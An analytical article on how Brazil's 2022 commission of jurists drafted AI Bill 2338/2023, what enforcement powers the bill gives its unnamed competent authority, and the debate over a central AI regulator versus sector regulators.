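# The 2022 jurist commission and the AI regulator in Brazil's original Bill 2338/2023

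## The commission of jurists and how it wrote the bill

Bill 2338/2023 (PL 2338/2023, from *projeto de lei*) is a proposed general law on artificial intelligence in Brazil. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Federal Senate, filed it on 3 May 2023. A commission of eighteen jurists, which the Senate abbreviates as CJSUBIA, had drafted the text over most of 2022. Their draft would give rights to people affected by AI systems, sort those systems by risk, and make one federal "competent authority" responsible for enforcement. The jurists left the choice of that authority to the executive.

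The ANPD and the sector regulators recur in the argument over that choice. The ANPD, the national data protection authority, enforces the general data protection law of 2018 (LGPD). Each sector regulator oversees a single field, as the Central Bank does for banking and Anatel for telecommunications. Brazilian regulatory agencies are usually autarchies (*autarquias*), public bodies with their own legal personality, separate from the ministries.

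### Three earlier bills

Congress was already considering AI bills when the jurists began their work. Pacheco (2023) describes them in the justification at the end of his bill, *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023*. PL 5.051/2019, by Senator Styvenson Valentim, set out principles for the use of AI. PL 21/2020, by Deputy Eduardo Bismarck, set out foundations, principles and guidelines for its development and application. PL 872/2021, by Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo, also dealt with the use of AI. Only Bismarck's bill had passed either house of Congress. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, had approved it and sent it to the Senate.

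Its thinness was deliberate, as Bismarck explained at the commission's first meeting on 30 March 2022 (Senado Federal, *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas*, 2022). He told the jurists that the deputies had not tried to foresee everything AI might involve. He said they wanted a bill of principles with some parameters that would leave room for Brazilian patents and university research, and so make the country richer.

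On 3 February 2022 the Senate joined the three bills so that they would move together. On 17 February Pacheco signed Act 4/2022, which created the commission. The idea came from Senator Eduardo Gomes, the Senate's rapporteur for the bills, meaning the member who reports on them and proposes a text. The jurists were to help prepare a *substitutivo*, a substitute text that replaces in full one or more bills already before a house. They had 120 days from their first meeting, and their advice did not bind the senators.

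### Who sat on it

Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission. Laura Schertel Mendes, who teaches civil law at the University of Brasília and at the private law school IDP, was the rapporteur and coordinated the drafting. Pacheco also appointed professors, practising lawyers and two members of the Senate's staff, Frederico Quadros D'Almeida and Victor Marcel Pinheiro. The members were all jurists. One of them, Juliano Maranhão, said at the first meeting that the subject also needed computer scientists, engineers and social scientists, and that he expected to hear from them at the hearings.

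At least five of the commission's eighteen members had a background in data protection, including the rapporteur, Mendes. Danilo Doneda had helped draft the LGPD, as Cueva recalled at the meeting of 1 December (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2022). Doneda and Fabrício da Mota Alves both represented the houses of Congress on the national data protection council. Miriam Wimmer was a director of the ANPD, the data protection authority, and on the first day Cueva described her as also representing it on the commission. Mendes and Bruno Bioni were also well known in the field.

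The opening statements only partly support the idea that the commission set out to write a second LGPD. Wimmer asked her colleagues to preserve what Brazil had already won with the LGPD. Doneda, though an architect of that law, warned that it was dangerous to see AI regulation as the next step after the 2014 internet law (the Marco Civil da Internet) and the LGPD, because nobody had yet settled the concepts and tools for AI as they had for those two laws. He wanted the commission to identify the topics on which a workable rule was already possible.

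### Hearings, seminar and drafting

The work plan had three stages: public participation, international experience, and then drafting. It covered four themes, the last of which was accountability, governance and enforcement, including the question of a regulatory body.

The commission held its hearings on 28 and 29 April and 12 and 13 May 2022, with three panels a day. Speakers came from universities, civil society groups, companies such as Google and Meta, and trade associations in banking, software and industry. The eleventh of the twelve panels, held on the last day, covered supervision under the title "institutional arrangements for enforcement". Doneda presided over that day's meeting, according to the minutes, Senado Federal's *Ata da 5ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022).

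Sources disagree about how many experts the commission heard, and most of the disagreement comes from rounding and from what each source counts. In Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022), the commission's final report, the jurists put the hearings at "more than fifty" speakers and the seminar at "more than twenty". Pacheco's figure of more than seventy covers both. Mendes spoke of about 60 guests at the hearings when she reviewed them on 18 May, in another of Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022), and IRIS's *Artificial intelligence in Brazil* (2022), a blog post from the day before, also has 60. The names bear her out. Cueva read the roll in his speech at the handover, Senado Federal's *Discurso Comissão de Juristas* (2022), and once the repeated entries are out it comes to 61 people for the hearings and 26 for the seminar. So the commission heard closer to ninety people than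 to seventy. (The length of the hearings is less tidy: Mendes put it at over 20 hours, the final report at over 30.)

Going by the affiliations in the same list, nobody at the hearings spoke for a Brazilian sector regulator, which is a gap that matters for a bill about who should regulate AI. Febraban, the banks' trade association, had a speaker, but the Central Bank did not. The Ministry of Economy and ABDI, an industrial development agency, both sent officials. The commission also took written contributions and extended the deadline for them to 10 June. The 102 it received included submissions from government, companies, academics, civil society and individuals.

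On 18 May, after Mendes had reviewed the hearings, the commission split into five subgroups, each of which would propose chapters of the draft. Clara Iglesias Keller coordinated the subgroup on concepts and principles, Wimmer the one on rights and governance rules, Bioni the one on risk categories and algorithmic impact assessment, Mariana Valente the one on innovation, and Doneda the one on supervision and enforcement. The final report gives these pairings. Cueva's speech can mislead because it lists the coordinators and the subjects in different orders. Three of the five coordinators were data protection specialists, including Doneda, who was in charge of the chapter on the regulator.

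The international seminar followed on 9 and 10 June, with seven panels. The participants included two European Commission officials, a lawyer from the US Federal Trade Commission and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. Several of the foreign experts advised against copying another country's law. The jurists repeated this point in their explanatory statement, writing that the draft should not be a legal transplant because Brazil had its own circumstances, including structural racism.

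The commission also asked the Senate's legislative consultancy, its in-house research staff, for a comparative study. The study ran to more than 600 pages and covered 31 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It examined the powers, make-up and workings of the authorities meant to regulate AI in each country, rather than AI law in general. The jurists therefore had foreign examples to draw on when they left the Brazilian authority unnamed.

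On 14 July, as the original 120 days were running out, Pacheco added another 120, which moved the deadline to 7 December. Most of the drafting took place in this second half of the year, and it is far harder to trace than the hearings. The Senate's log of the commission's formal meetings, Senado Federal (2022), lists only one meeting, on 20 October, between the seminar and the final vote. In Senado Federal's final report, the jurists list eleven more working sessions between June and November, but they give only the dates and don't record what anyone argued. The record therefore contains much detail about what went into the draft but little about how the members chose between options.

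### The vote and the filing

The commission approved its report on 1 December 2022, at a meeting that lasted 49 minutes. Cueva asked whether any member wished to comment, and none did. He then put the text to a vote in the usual Senate manner, asking those in favour to stay as they were.

Mendes then stressed that the text was unanimous, something she thought none of them had imagined they would achieve. The final report also records the vote as unanimous. There is no reason to doubt this, but such a vote leaves no record of members' individual positions. At the first meeting, Ana Frazão had predicted that the members would agree on principles and aims but differ over how to reach them. Cueva called the result a consensus that perhaps reflected the members' "average opinion". This suggests that every member could accept the text, though they may not have preferred every clause. Filipe Medon,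 another member, said at the same meeting as Mendes that the work was not finished and that public participation would now continue in Congress.

Doneda, who had coordinated the drafting on supervision, was too ill to attend. He died before the handover on 6 December, and the commission dedicated the report to his memory.

Formally, the jurists had written a substitute for three existing bills, and the Senate's log for 8 December 2022 provides for attaching their report to those bills. But in May 2023 Pacheco filed the text under his own name as a new bill, thanking the jurists for the final text "which I now present". On 15 August 2023 the Senate created a temporary committee on AI, also on Pacheco's initiative. According to Gomes's report for that committee, all the AI bills, including the older ones, then moved through the Senate together.

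### The complaint about starting afresh

RedeGN's *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil*, an opinion article published after the new committee was created, complains that the commission wrote a new bill from scratch, although the Chamber had already passed one, and never justified this in its report.

The complaint is weak on procedure. A substitute text is by definition a full replacement, and Pacheco had asked for one. At the first meeting, Cueva had also presented the work as a continuation of the process the Chamber had begun and promised to draw on its earlier hearings.

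The critics have more of a point about justification. In the explanatory statement that opens the final report, the jurists defend their own design at length but mention the three earlier bills only as the texts that theirs would replace. Their reasons for going further are in the transcripts. Mendes gave the fullest account on 18 May, when she told the commission that every day of the hearings had shown the need to go beyond the existing bills and make rights and duties more concrete. She thought principles could guide judges well but were less useful to a developer who needs to know what to do. She also had particular defects in mind. Specialists had firmly criticised PL 21/2020 for making fault the main basis of civil liability, which leaves the victim to prove it, and the researcher Maria Cecília Oliveira Gomes had pointed out that none of the three bills laid down a procedure for assessing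 risk. On 1 December Mendes was more diplomatic, crediting the Chamber with a pioneering effort that had brought in internationally recognised principles and identified the role of those who build and use AI. She said the commission had tried to build on that work.

There was less agreement on the need for a more concrete law than she implied. According to the final report's summary of the hearings, most speakers wanted more than a declaration of principles, but the lawyer Ana Paula Bialer argued for keeping the law to principles, and Caitlin Mulholland, a civil liability scholar, thought anything further was premature. Gisela Sampaio da Cruz Guedes doubted whether Brazil needed an AI bill at all.

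Some members also wanted a more substantive law before the hearings began. On 30 March, Medon warned against a law that merely repeated principles from international documents, Keller advised caution about the existing text's encouragement of self-regulation, and Alves wanted to discuss a role for the state in enforcement. The hearings supported and added detail to views these members already held.

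Writing a new text instead of amending PL 21/2020 was a defensible choice. Speakers at the hearings had complained that PL 21/2020 had no means of enforcement or sanctions, and one of them, the political scientist Fernando Filgueiras, suggested that an AI law could itself define a regulatory body. Adding all of that to a bill of principles would have meant rewriting most of it anyway.

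## What the original text gave the competent authority

Most of Chapter VIII (articles 32 to 43) of Pacheco's bill sets out the means of enforcement that PL 21/2020 lacked. The bill mostly uses "governance" to refer to the internal controls in Chapter IV for companies and public bodies that supply or use AI, rather than to enforcement. A supplier (*fornecedor*) develops an AI system for the market or for its own service, and an operator (*operador*) uses one for anything other than private, non-professional purposes. The bill calls both "AI agents", a term that does not refer to software agents here.

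Chapter IV sets basic duties for every system, such as transparency, data management and security. It sets stricter ones for high-risk systems, meaning those used for any of the fourteen purposes in article 17. Public bodies must also hold a consultation and a hearing before they use a high-risk system. Chapter VIII sets out who checks compliance. Without a regulator, a company could still do everything in Chapter IV, but nobody in government would check that it had.

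### The commission's draft and the filed bill

The jurists designed the supervisory system. Chapter VIII of the bill Pacheco filed in May 2023 is the same in substance as Chapter VIII of the draft in Senado Federal's final report of December 2022. Pacheco's version puts the sanctions in numerical order (the draft went from III to V and back to IV), renumbers a section, changes some letters to Roman numerals, spells out an abbreviation and edits the punctuation. Article 32 still has two paragraphs, each headed "sole paragraph".

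One small edit outside the chapter affects the authority's powers. Article 18 lists nine grounds for adding to the lists of risky systems. In the draft, one of them was a high potential for "material and moral" harm. The filed bill changed this to "material or moral", which is easier to meet. The change may only be copy-editing, and it would rarely matter, since any one ground is enough and others are broader.

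Pacheco also added a sentence to his justification telling senators that the executive would designate the authority. The jurists' explanatory statement refers to an institutional arrangement for supervision but does not mention who would designate the authority.

### Definition and designation

Article 4, V defines the competent authority as the organ or entity of the federal administration that oversees, implements and enforces the law throughout the country. In Brazilian administrative law, an organ (*órgão*) is a unit within a larger public body and has no legal personality of its own, while an entity (*entidade*) does. The definition is broad enough to cover either a department of a ministry or an autarchy.

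The opening sentence of article 32 provides that the executive will designate a competent authority to see that the law is implemented and enforced. The only limit on the choice is that the body must be federal. Under article 33, this body is the central one for applying the law and for setting the rules and guidelines to implement it.

Article 32 goes on to list thirteen tasks, and the earlier chapters add more.

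### Making rules

The authority has a general power to issue rules for applying the law. Article 32 names four subjects in particular:

- how people exercise their rights
- how to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, the documented study of risks and safeguards that every high-risk system needs
- what information about the use of AI must be public, and in what form
- how to certify the development and use of high-risk systems

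No article makes certification compulsory, so the authority would first have to determine what purpose a certificate would serve. It would also decide when outside professionals must conduct or audit an impact assessment (article 23) and how often companies must update one (articles 24 and 25). It could add elements to the assessment, such as the participation of affected groups.

The competent authority's strongest rule-making power is in article 18, under which it updates the lists of high-risk and excessive-risk systems by identifying new cases. Article 14 bans excessive-risk systems, such as those that use subliminal techniques to induce people to harm themselves, so each addition to that list would ban something new without a vote in Congress. One of the nine possible grounds for adding a system is that it could negatively affect the exercise of rights or the use of a service, which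 seems true of almost any important system. The article has no procedure for removing a system from either list.

In a technical note written for the digital rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede, Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023) recommended that the bill allow the authority to ban additional uses of AI. On a plain reading, article 18 already allowed this.

Article 16 is more puzzling, because it makes the authority responsible for regulating excessive-risk systems, which article 14 bans. The text supports two readings. The jurists may have meant the authority to define the limits of the bans. For instance, article 14 prohibits the state from scoring people's social behaviour only where this is "illegitimate or disproportionate", and somebody has to decide when it is. Or they may have had in mind article 15, in the same section, which allows continuous remote biometric identification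 in public spaces under a specific federal law and with a judge's authorisation.

### Receiving reports

The authority would learn about AI systems mainly from the people who build and run them. Before a system goes on the market or into service, its supplier must make a preliminary assessment of its risk (article 13). If that assessment finds the system to be high risk, an algorithmic impact assessment becomes compulsory, and under article 22 the authority receives both documents. No article requires the authority's approval before launch.

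If the answer is anything lower, the supplier documents the assessment and keeps it. A company that wrongly rated its own system as low-risk would thus also keep it out of the authority's sight. (Public bodies have less room to do this, because article 21 makes them publish their preliminary assessments whatever the level of risk.)

Other channels partly fill the gap. Suppliers and operators who discover an unexpected risk to people's rights must immediately tell the authority and the people affected (article 24). They must also report serious security incidents (article 31), including danger to life, interruptions of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, and serious violations of fundamental rights. The authority sets the deadline for these reports, checks how serious the incident is, and can order measures to reverse or limit its effects. Individuals can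 also petition the authority once they have shown that a complaint went unresolved, but article 32 provides for petitions only against operators, not against a system's developer.

Under article 43, the authority would create and maintain a public database of high-risk AI containing the public parts of the impact assessments, subject to trade secret protection.

### Investigating and punishing

Article 13 allows the authority to reclassify a system after notifying the company, and to order an impact assessment to help an ongoing investigation. If the system is reclassified as high-risk, the company must meet all the stricter duties and may be penalized if its preliminary assessment was fraudulent, incomplete or untrue.

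The authority may at any time ask public bodies for a specific report on an AI system they develop or use, including the nature of the data, but no matching clause covers companies. Azevedo and colleagues asked for an express power to audit AI systems, even where trade secrets were involved, if the authority had good reason to believe that a system broke the law. They also wanted it to be able to compel information in its proceedings. The request seems well founded. The general power to supervise and enforce may already imply both powers, but a company facing suspension would have every reason to contest an implied power in court.

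Article 36 provides for six sanctions: a warning, a fine, publication of the infraction, exclusion from regulatory sandboxes for up to five years, suspension of the system, and a ban on processing particular databases. Suspension can be partial or total, temporary or permanent. The authority can also take preventive measures before a case ends, including periodic fines, if it has grounds to fear harm that would be hard to repair.

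For a private company, the fine can reach 2% of the Brazilian revenue of the company, its group or its conglomerate in the last financial year, excluding taxes, with a ceiling of R$50 million per infraction. The ceiling lowers the maximum fine only when that revenue exceeds R$2.5 billion.

| Group revenue in Brazil | 2% of revenue | Maximum fine per infraction | Maximum as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
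| R$100 million | R$2 million | R$2 million | 2% |
| R$1 billion | R$20 million | R$20 million | 2% |
| R$2.5 billion | R$50 million | R$50 million | 2% |
| R$10 billion | R$200 million | R$50 million | 0.5% |
| R$50 billion | R$1 billion | R$50 million | 0.1% |

A single fine therefore burdens the biggest companies least. How much this matters depends on how infractions are counted, since fines apply "per infraction" and the bill has no rule for deciding whether a fault that affects ten thousand customers is one infraction or ten thousand.

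Suspension is the heavier threat for a large company. For excessive-risk systems, the authority must impose at least a fine and, on a legal entity, a partial or total suspension of "its activities". Read literally, that phrase covers the company's business as well as the banned system.

Before imposing penalties, the authority would have to regulate the procedure, consult the public on it, and publish its methods for calculating them (Article 37). Companies would have a right to defend themselves and to appeal, although no article identifies who would hear the appeal. The authority could also settle a case by accepting a formal undertaking from the company.

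### Promoting good practice

The same body would also help draft, update and carry out the Brazilian AI Strategy, produce studies, cooperate with authorities abroad and encourage codes of conduct. Companies could write these codes alone or through associations. The authority could set up a procedure for approving them, and would have to take voluntary adherence into account when deciding on sanctions (article 30). It could also set lighter conditions for small businesses and startups.

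Articles 38 to 40 allow the competent authority to authorise regulatory sandboxes, supervised settings in which companies try out new uses of AI. An applicant must present an innovative project, its expected benefits and a plan for winding it down. The authority can restrict or stop the trial, and the participants remain liable for any harm they cause to others (article 41).

### Sector regulators and public consultation

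Many of the purposes in article 17 are in fields that already have a regulator, such as credit, health and electricity. The bill deals with this overlap in four places.

Article 18 requires the authority to consult the relevant sector regulator, if there is one, before changing the risk lists. Article 33 makes the authority the central body. Under article 34, the authority and the sector regulators coordinate their activities "in the corresponding spheres", and the authority maintains a permanent forum for communicating with them. A sector regulator that runs a sandbox involving AI must inform the authority, which may comment on whether the trial complies with the law. Article 35 requires a public consultation, a public hearing and a regulatory impact analysis for all the authority's rules, following the 2019 law on federal regulatory agencies where applicable.

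The public can comment on every rule, but the text explicitly requires consultation with sector regulators only for the risk lists. For other rules, a regulator such as the Central Bank would have to rely on the general duty to coordinate.

None of the four articles provides for a disagreement between the authority and a sector regulator. The authority must consult the sector regulator on the lists but need not follow its advice. It can comment on a sector regulator's sandbox but has no express power to stop it. The bill contains no arbiter, no deadline for an opinion and no rule about whose interpretation prevails. "Central body" could mean the body that makes the final decision, in which case article 33 settles most conflicts in the authority's favour. It could also mean a coordinator that keeps otherwise independent regulators consistent, which is closer to the language of article 34.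 The forum's purpose is also ambiguous. It exists to facilitate "their" regulatory, supervisory and sanctioning powers, and the Portuguese *suas* can refer to the authority's powers or the sector regulators'.

Penalties can also overlap, because sanctions under the AI law do not replace those in consumer law, the LGPD or sector legislation. When the authority sets its own penalty, it has to consider any other administrative sanction already imposed with final effect for the same act, which may reduce the new penalty but doesn't rule it out.

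### A bank's credit-scoring system

A bank that builds its own model to score loan applicants, for example, is both the supplier and the operator. It makes the preliminary assessment before using the model. It should classify the model as high risk, because Article 17, V covers systems that evaluate people's capacity to take on debt or set their credit rating.

The bank now has to document the model, log its operation automatically, test its accuracy and robustness, check the data for bias and make the results explainable (article 20). Qualified professionals with functional independence carry out the algorithmic impact assessment, which consists of preparation, risk identification, mitigation and monitoring. The bank shares both assessments with the authority but does not have to wait for a reply. The public conclusions go into the database.

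If the bank turns down an applicant, she can ask for an explanation, which the bank must provide within fifteen days, or thirty in a complex case. She can also contest the score and request human review. If the bank doesn't resolve her complaint, she can petition the authority.

If the bank then discovers that the model gives lower scores to people from poor neighbourhoods without a legitimate reason, it must immediately inform the authority and the people affected. If the discrimination amounts to a serious violation of fundamental rights, the bank must also report it as a serious incident, and the authority can order the bank to correct the model.

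A less careful bank might have rated the model as low-risk. The authority would probably not learn of the rating until a customer complained or something went wrong. The authority could then reclassify the model, order the missing impact assessment and open a case over both the model and the false rating.

If the bank's group had R$4 billion in Brazilian revenue, 2% would be R$80 million, so the R$50 million ceiling would limit the fine for each infraction to 1.25% of revenue. The authority would weigh twelve criteria, including the gravity of the breach, the bank's good faith and how quickly it corrected the fault. It could also suspend the model, with or without a fine, and losing its scoring system could cost a large lender more than the fine. The bank would still owe full compensation to the people it harmed.

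The Central Bank also supervises this bank, and might consider the model a sound way to control credit risk while the AI authority considered it discriminatory. The two regulators would have a duty to coordinate and a forum for discussion, but no procedure for deciding the matter if they still disagreed.

### What the text does not contain

For a body with powers to ban products and suspend businesses, the bill has very little on the body itself. It does not include:

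- a named authority
- a deadline by which the executive must designate one
- any guarantee of independence
- fixed terms for its directors, or protection against dismissal
- a budget or a source of revenue
- an advisory council

The Senate's December 2024 replacement for Pacheco's text does name a body, putting the ANPD in charge of coordinating a new National AI Regulation and Governance System (SIA), according to Congresso em Foco's *Senado deve votar regulamentação da IA nesta terça*.

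Azevedo and colleagues welcomed a central authority, which they expected to make the interpretation of the law more uniform, but they considered guarantees of its independence essential. They wanted article 32 to state that independence outright. In their view, the authority had to be an autarchy with control of its own budget, directors with security of tenure, and the final say within the administration, so that companies could not appeal its decisions to a ministry. They had no objection to the ANPD taking on the role if it received wider powers, more money and more expert staff.

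The best argument for requiring an independent authority is that it would supervise other public bodies, including those that use AI in policing and welfare. A unit within a ministry would find it difficult to suspend a system that the same government had chosen to buy. The executive could have designated an existing autarchy whose own statute already guaranteed its independence, but the bill did not require this, so a government that preferred a weak regulator could lawfully have designated one.

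The missing deadline causes a more immediate problem, because under article 45 the whole law takes effect one year after publication. Within that year the executive would have to choose and equip a body, which would have to complete impact analyses, consultations and hearings before issuing its first rules. If the executive were late, companies would still have to assess their systems, but there would be nobody to receive the assessments, set the deadline for reporting incidents or publish the methods for calculating fines. In the meantime, people could still defend their rights in court, individually or collectively, under article 6.

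## One central authority or many sector regulators

The commission gave a single federal body the main role in supervising AI, although most contributors who raised the subject with it in 2022 had preferred to rely on existing regulators. The debate tended to merge the question of whether the same AI rules should apply in every field with that of who should enforce them, though a country can have common rules and many enforcers, as several contributors wanted.

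### The case for sector regulators

PL 21/2020, the bill the Chamber had passed, leaned towards the sector regulators. Article 6, II called for public action sector by sector, a provision that Tainá Junquilho welcomed at the hearings. But she noted that while the next item required the state to regulate according to risk, the article did not specify who would classify the risks.

In the Senado Federal's final report, the jurists write that most speakers at the hearings supported sectoral regulation. Their footnote quotes ten of the 61 speakers, so "most" probably means most of those who addressed the point. The jurists quote only three speakers in favour of a dedicated AI regulator.

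The main argument for relying on sector regulators was their expertise. Sergio Paulo Gallindo wanted existing agencies to lead the analysis of what AI does in their own fields. Loren Spíndola thought Brazil was already closer to the decentralised model of the United States, and warned that grouping AI systems together regardless of use or risk would hold back the technology.

Other speakers doubted that Brazil could build a new agency. Virgílio Almeida said it would need highly qualified staff whom companies were also competing to hire, and suggested dividing the work among existing agencies. Ana Paula Bialer said it would also be hard to fund. Crisleine Yamaji, who spoke about banking, questioned whether the country was mature enough for a body in charge of AI. She also asked the commission to avoid *bis in idem*, which here means two authorities acting against a company over the same conduct.

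Fernando Filgueiras had suggested that the law define a regulatory body, but he found it very hard to imagine one regulator taking on the whole job. He proposed a "polycentric" model, in which existing public bodies would regulate AI according to common criteria in the law.

Business groups were even more united in their written contributions. Brasscom, an association of technology companies, opposed a central AI agency, as did the industry confederation CNI. Camara-e.net, which represents online commerce, predicted conflicts over jurisdiction. Zetta, an association of financial technology companies, wanted sector rules to prevail over the AI law, which would apply only to matters those rules did not cover.

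The banks' association, Febraban, called a new authority premature "for now", but it also wanted the AI law to apply to all economic agents without distinction, to avoid giving some of them artificial advantages. These positions are in tension because, if a bank and a technology company offer the same product under different regulators, somebody has to make sure that both regulators interpret the AI law in the same way.

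Some of the opposition was really opposition to PL 21/2020. Raquel Lima Saraiva argued that a supervisory authority made no sense under a law of principles, and Coalizão Direitos na Rede and IP.rec, a research institute in Recife, wrote that such a body would be born without functions. Saraiva wanted a much stronger law, with sanctions. Her objection, like theirs, therefore lost most of its force once the jurists had written duties for a regulator to enforce. (She had a second one, that Brazil should stop piling up a new authority for every subject it regulates, and this still applied.)

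### The case for one authority

Ivar Hartmann told the commission he was convinced that Brazil needed to discuss an independent agency specifically for AI, and the jurists record his view that a decentralised approach would not work. Alexandre Pacheco da Silva wanted an authority to set the criteria for assessing risk, including the level at which a risk becomes unacceptable. Paloma Mendes asked for an independent regulator with members from several sectors and disciplines.

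The contribution listed in the final report under FGV Direito SP, a law school in São Paulo, makes a fuller argument. *A Regulação da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (Cintra, Sianavas and colleagues, 2022), written by five third-year students, starts from a problem in civil liability. A person harmed by an AI system normally has to show that the system caused the harm, which may be impossible without knowing how it works, but the company has a legitimate interest in keeping that secret. The students cite a 2020 labour case in which Uber resisted a request to produce its algorithm for expert examination, arguing that disclosure would violate its trade secrets.

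Cintra and colleagues argued that a statute is too general to settle how much a company should disclose in each case. A regulator could keep the information confidential and release only what the case required. It would need technical staff, the freedom to adapt quickly and protection from political pressure, so they recommended an autonomous agency, preferably a converted ANPD.

The commission's draft dealt with part of this problem through its liability rules. The victim of a high-risk system would not have to prove fault, and for other systems the law would presume it. But the victim would still have to show that the system caused the harm, so a trusted body with access to the algorithm would remain useful. The case for having only one such body is less clear, because the Central Bank could examine a bank's model in confidence as well as a general AI regulator could. The students' argument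 for a general regulator is strongest where no sector regulator exists, as in their own example of ride-hailing apps, which no federal agency regulates.

### Proposals for a coordinator

Many supporters of sectoral regulation also wanted somebody to hold it together. James Görgen, whom the jurists count among them, worried about scattered rules. Luca Belli accepted sectoral regulation as long as the sectors did not end up with overlapping or contradictory requirements. The contributors had quite different ideas about what the centre should do:

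| Who proposed it | Role of the centre | Role of the sector regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Andriei Gutierrez | An interministerial committee that might classify categories of risk | Define the details and apply them |
| Rony Vainzof | A council of regulators, business, academia and civil society that gives guidance and advice | Apply the general law in their own fields |
| José Renato Laranjeira | A central regulator that coordinates the others | Regulate their own fields |
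| Ministry of Economy's innovation office | A national authority for strategy and for policies that cut across sectors | Monitor and supervise companies, and inform the national authority |
| CIPL, a policy group listed under the private sector | A coordinating centre or cooperation forum | Supervise and enforce, with the ANPD among them |

The Ministry of Economy's innovation office (SIN/ME) gave priority to regulation by expert sector bodies, but considered it unreasonable to have no general rights, duties and responsibilities that applied across all sectors. The law firm Peck Advogados proposed a similar hybrid, with a national commission and sector commissions.

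Bialer doubted that even a coordinating committee would work, since a single group could hardly know every field well enough to propose safeguards. She suggested separate committees at Anatel and at Anvisa, the health regulator. These would solve the problem of expertise but could still contradict each other, which was Belli's concern.

### What foreign experience could show

The foreign experts at the June seminar did not agree on a model either. David Vladeck described the United States' sectoral approach, using the example of high-speed trading, where existing market regulators must ensure that automated tools do not operate unfairly. Irina Orssich presented the European Union's proposed AI Act as a "horizontal" law, the same for every sector, with a competent national authority in each country.

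Several speakers called for independent supervision without saying whether one body should carry it out. Jake Okechukwu Effoduh recommended a coordinating agency and supervision by the agencies in each field. Bojana Bellamy saw no need for a separate AI regulation and wanted data protection regulators to cooperate with those for competition, consumers, finance and other sectors, as in the United Kingdom.

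The Senate consultants' study of OECD countries, reproduced in Senado Federal's final report, found just as much variety. Some governments concentrated on ethics and others on traditional sectoral regulation, and some arrangements were more centralised than others. A few countries had bodies in operation, while others had only proposals or, apparently, no concrete plans. Japan and the United Kingdom had compared the options in most depth. South Korea stood out for removing legal barriers to AI, and Germany for the number of its initiatives.

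Germany is also difficult to label as centralised or sectoral. In 2020 a parliamentary study commission recommended that sector authorities take the main role in supervising AI because they already had the expertise. The government's updated strategy that year planned a central body, but only to certify AI systems used by the security authorities.

Most of the new bodies in the entries for other countries were not regulators with the power to fine companies. Australia had a National AI Centre to help businesses adopt the technology, Austria had an advisory council on robotics and AI, and Sweden had a committee to find legal obstacles to innovation. Turkey planned a steering committee to monitor its national strategy.

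The consultants worked from published documents, mainly national AI strategies. They used Google Translate for foreign texts, corrected the translations where necessary, and left out countries on which they found nothing relevant. This is a reasonable way to collect options quickly, but it records only what governments planned or announced. Hardly any of these governments had an AI law to enforce, so the method cannot show whether a central authority enforces the law better than several sector regulators.

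Counting countries doesn't settle the matter either, because many of the entries aren't separate judgements in favour of decentralisation. The consultants noted that many governments, especially in the European Union, seemed reluctant to design a national model and preferred to follow supranational bodies. The study supports the jurists' view that Brazil had no ready-made foreign model to copy, but it provides little other evidence for either side.

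### Mendes's two accounts

When Mendes summed up the hearings on 18 May 2022, she reported a consensus on several subjects, including the need to regulate AI. She also reported a debate over whether supervision should be decentralised among the existing agencies or centralised, possibly under a central agency. According to the Senado Federal's transcript, she added that speakers saw a need for a coordinating mechanism even in a decentralised system, and that the pending bills lacked one. The nature and powers of the body were also in dispute.

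This account was fair, though it made the two sides sound more evenly matched than they appear in the final report. It also identified that they were closest on the idea of a coordinator, which both supporters of sector regulators, such as Görgen, and people who wanted a strong central authority could accept.

By 1 December the commission had chosen a central authority. According to the Senado Federal's transcript, Mendes said the hearings and written contributions had made clear that the question of whether to centralise governance was essential to legal certainty. She explained that somebody had to receive and examine the impact assessments, update the list of high-risk purposes and monitor whether high-risk systems met their obligations. She told her colleagues that they had opted for a competent authority that the executive would designate.

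She told the commission that the assessments had to go to *uma autoridade*, which in Portuguese can mean either "an authority" or "one authority". This wording leaves a gap in the argument, because one can easily accept that some public body must do each of these jobs without accepting that the same body must do all of them.

In their explanatory statement of 6 December, the jurists link supervision to predictable interpretation and legal certainty, as Mendes had done, but they do not discuss the sectoral alternative that many contributors had recommended.

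### Which tasks need a single body

Of the tasks Mendes named, updating the high-risk list most clearly needs a single decision-maker. She described the list as closed, so that companies would know what was on it, which means someone must have the power to add to it. If each regulator kept its own list, the same recruitment software might be high risk when a bank used it but not when a hospital did. A new use might also fall outside every regulator's field.

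But the body that keeps the list does not have to supervise companies. Gutierrez's interministerial committee could have kept it, or the kind of council Junquilho had in mind, modelled on the committee that steers Brazil's internet policy. Mendes's reason also depends on accepting a legal list, which Brasscom rejected because it wanted companies to classify their own systems and the law to leave high-risk activities undefined.

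Sending impact assessments to a single authority would be simpler for companies, and the public database would need one operator. But understanding the assessments takes knowledge of the field. The Central Bank, for example, is better placed than a general AI regulator to judge whether a credit model measures risk properly. One body could have received all the assessments and passed them on to the relevant regulator.

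The central authority would still have had to examine some high-risk systems itself. Recruitment and education are both on the high-risk list, and neither has its own regulatory agency, as telecommunications does in Anatel. A purely sectoral system would leave these fields to ministries or to nobody. Brasscom's proposal for sector regulators to deal with AI in "regulated sectors" does not cover other fields.

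Sector regulators could have taken on monitoring more easily than any other task, because they already inspect the companies in their fields. SIN/ME's hybrid model left monitoring to them. A central body would be needed mainly for fields without a regulator and for public uses such as criminal investigation and border control.

There is a better argument for central monitoring than the one Mendes gave. Almeida's point about scarce experts also counts against the sectoral model, because a dozen regulators would each have to recruit people who understand AI, while one authority could build a single team. Sector regulators might also put their own mandates first. A banking supervisor, for example, might put sound lending ahead of fair treatment. Both points make it reasonable to give a central authority some power over companies that already have a regulator, but they don't show that it should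 be the main supervisor.

A central authority's effect on legal certainty depends on the company. A supplier that sells one system to banks, hospitals and schools would benefit from a single interpreter of the law. A bank that uses AI only in its own business would go from one supervisor to two. For that bank, certainty depends on knowing whose decision prevails if the two disagree. Zetta had proposed that sector norms prevail, but the draft has no rule on this.

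Mendes's reasons therefore justify a central body that keeps the list, runs the database and covers the fields that have no regulator. SIN/ME's hybrid could have satisfied all of those reasons with few changes. The commission went further by giving the central authority direct powers to supervise and punish companies in sectors that already had a regulator.

### Duplicated supervision

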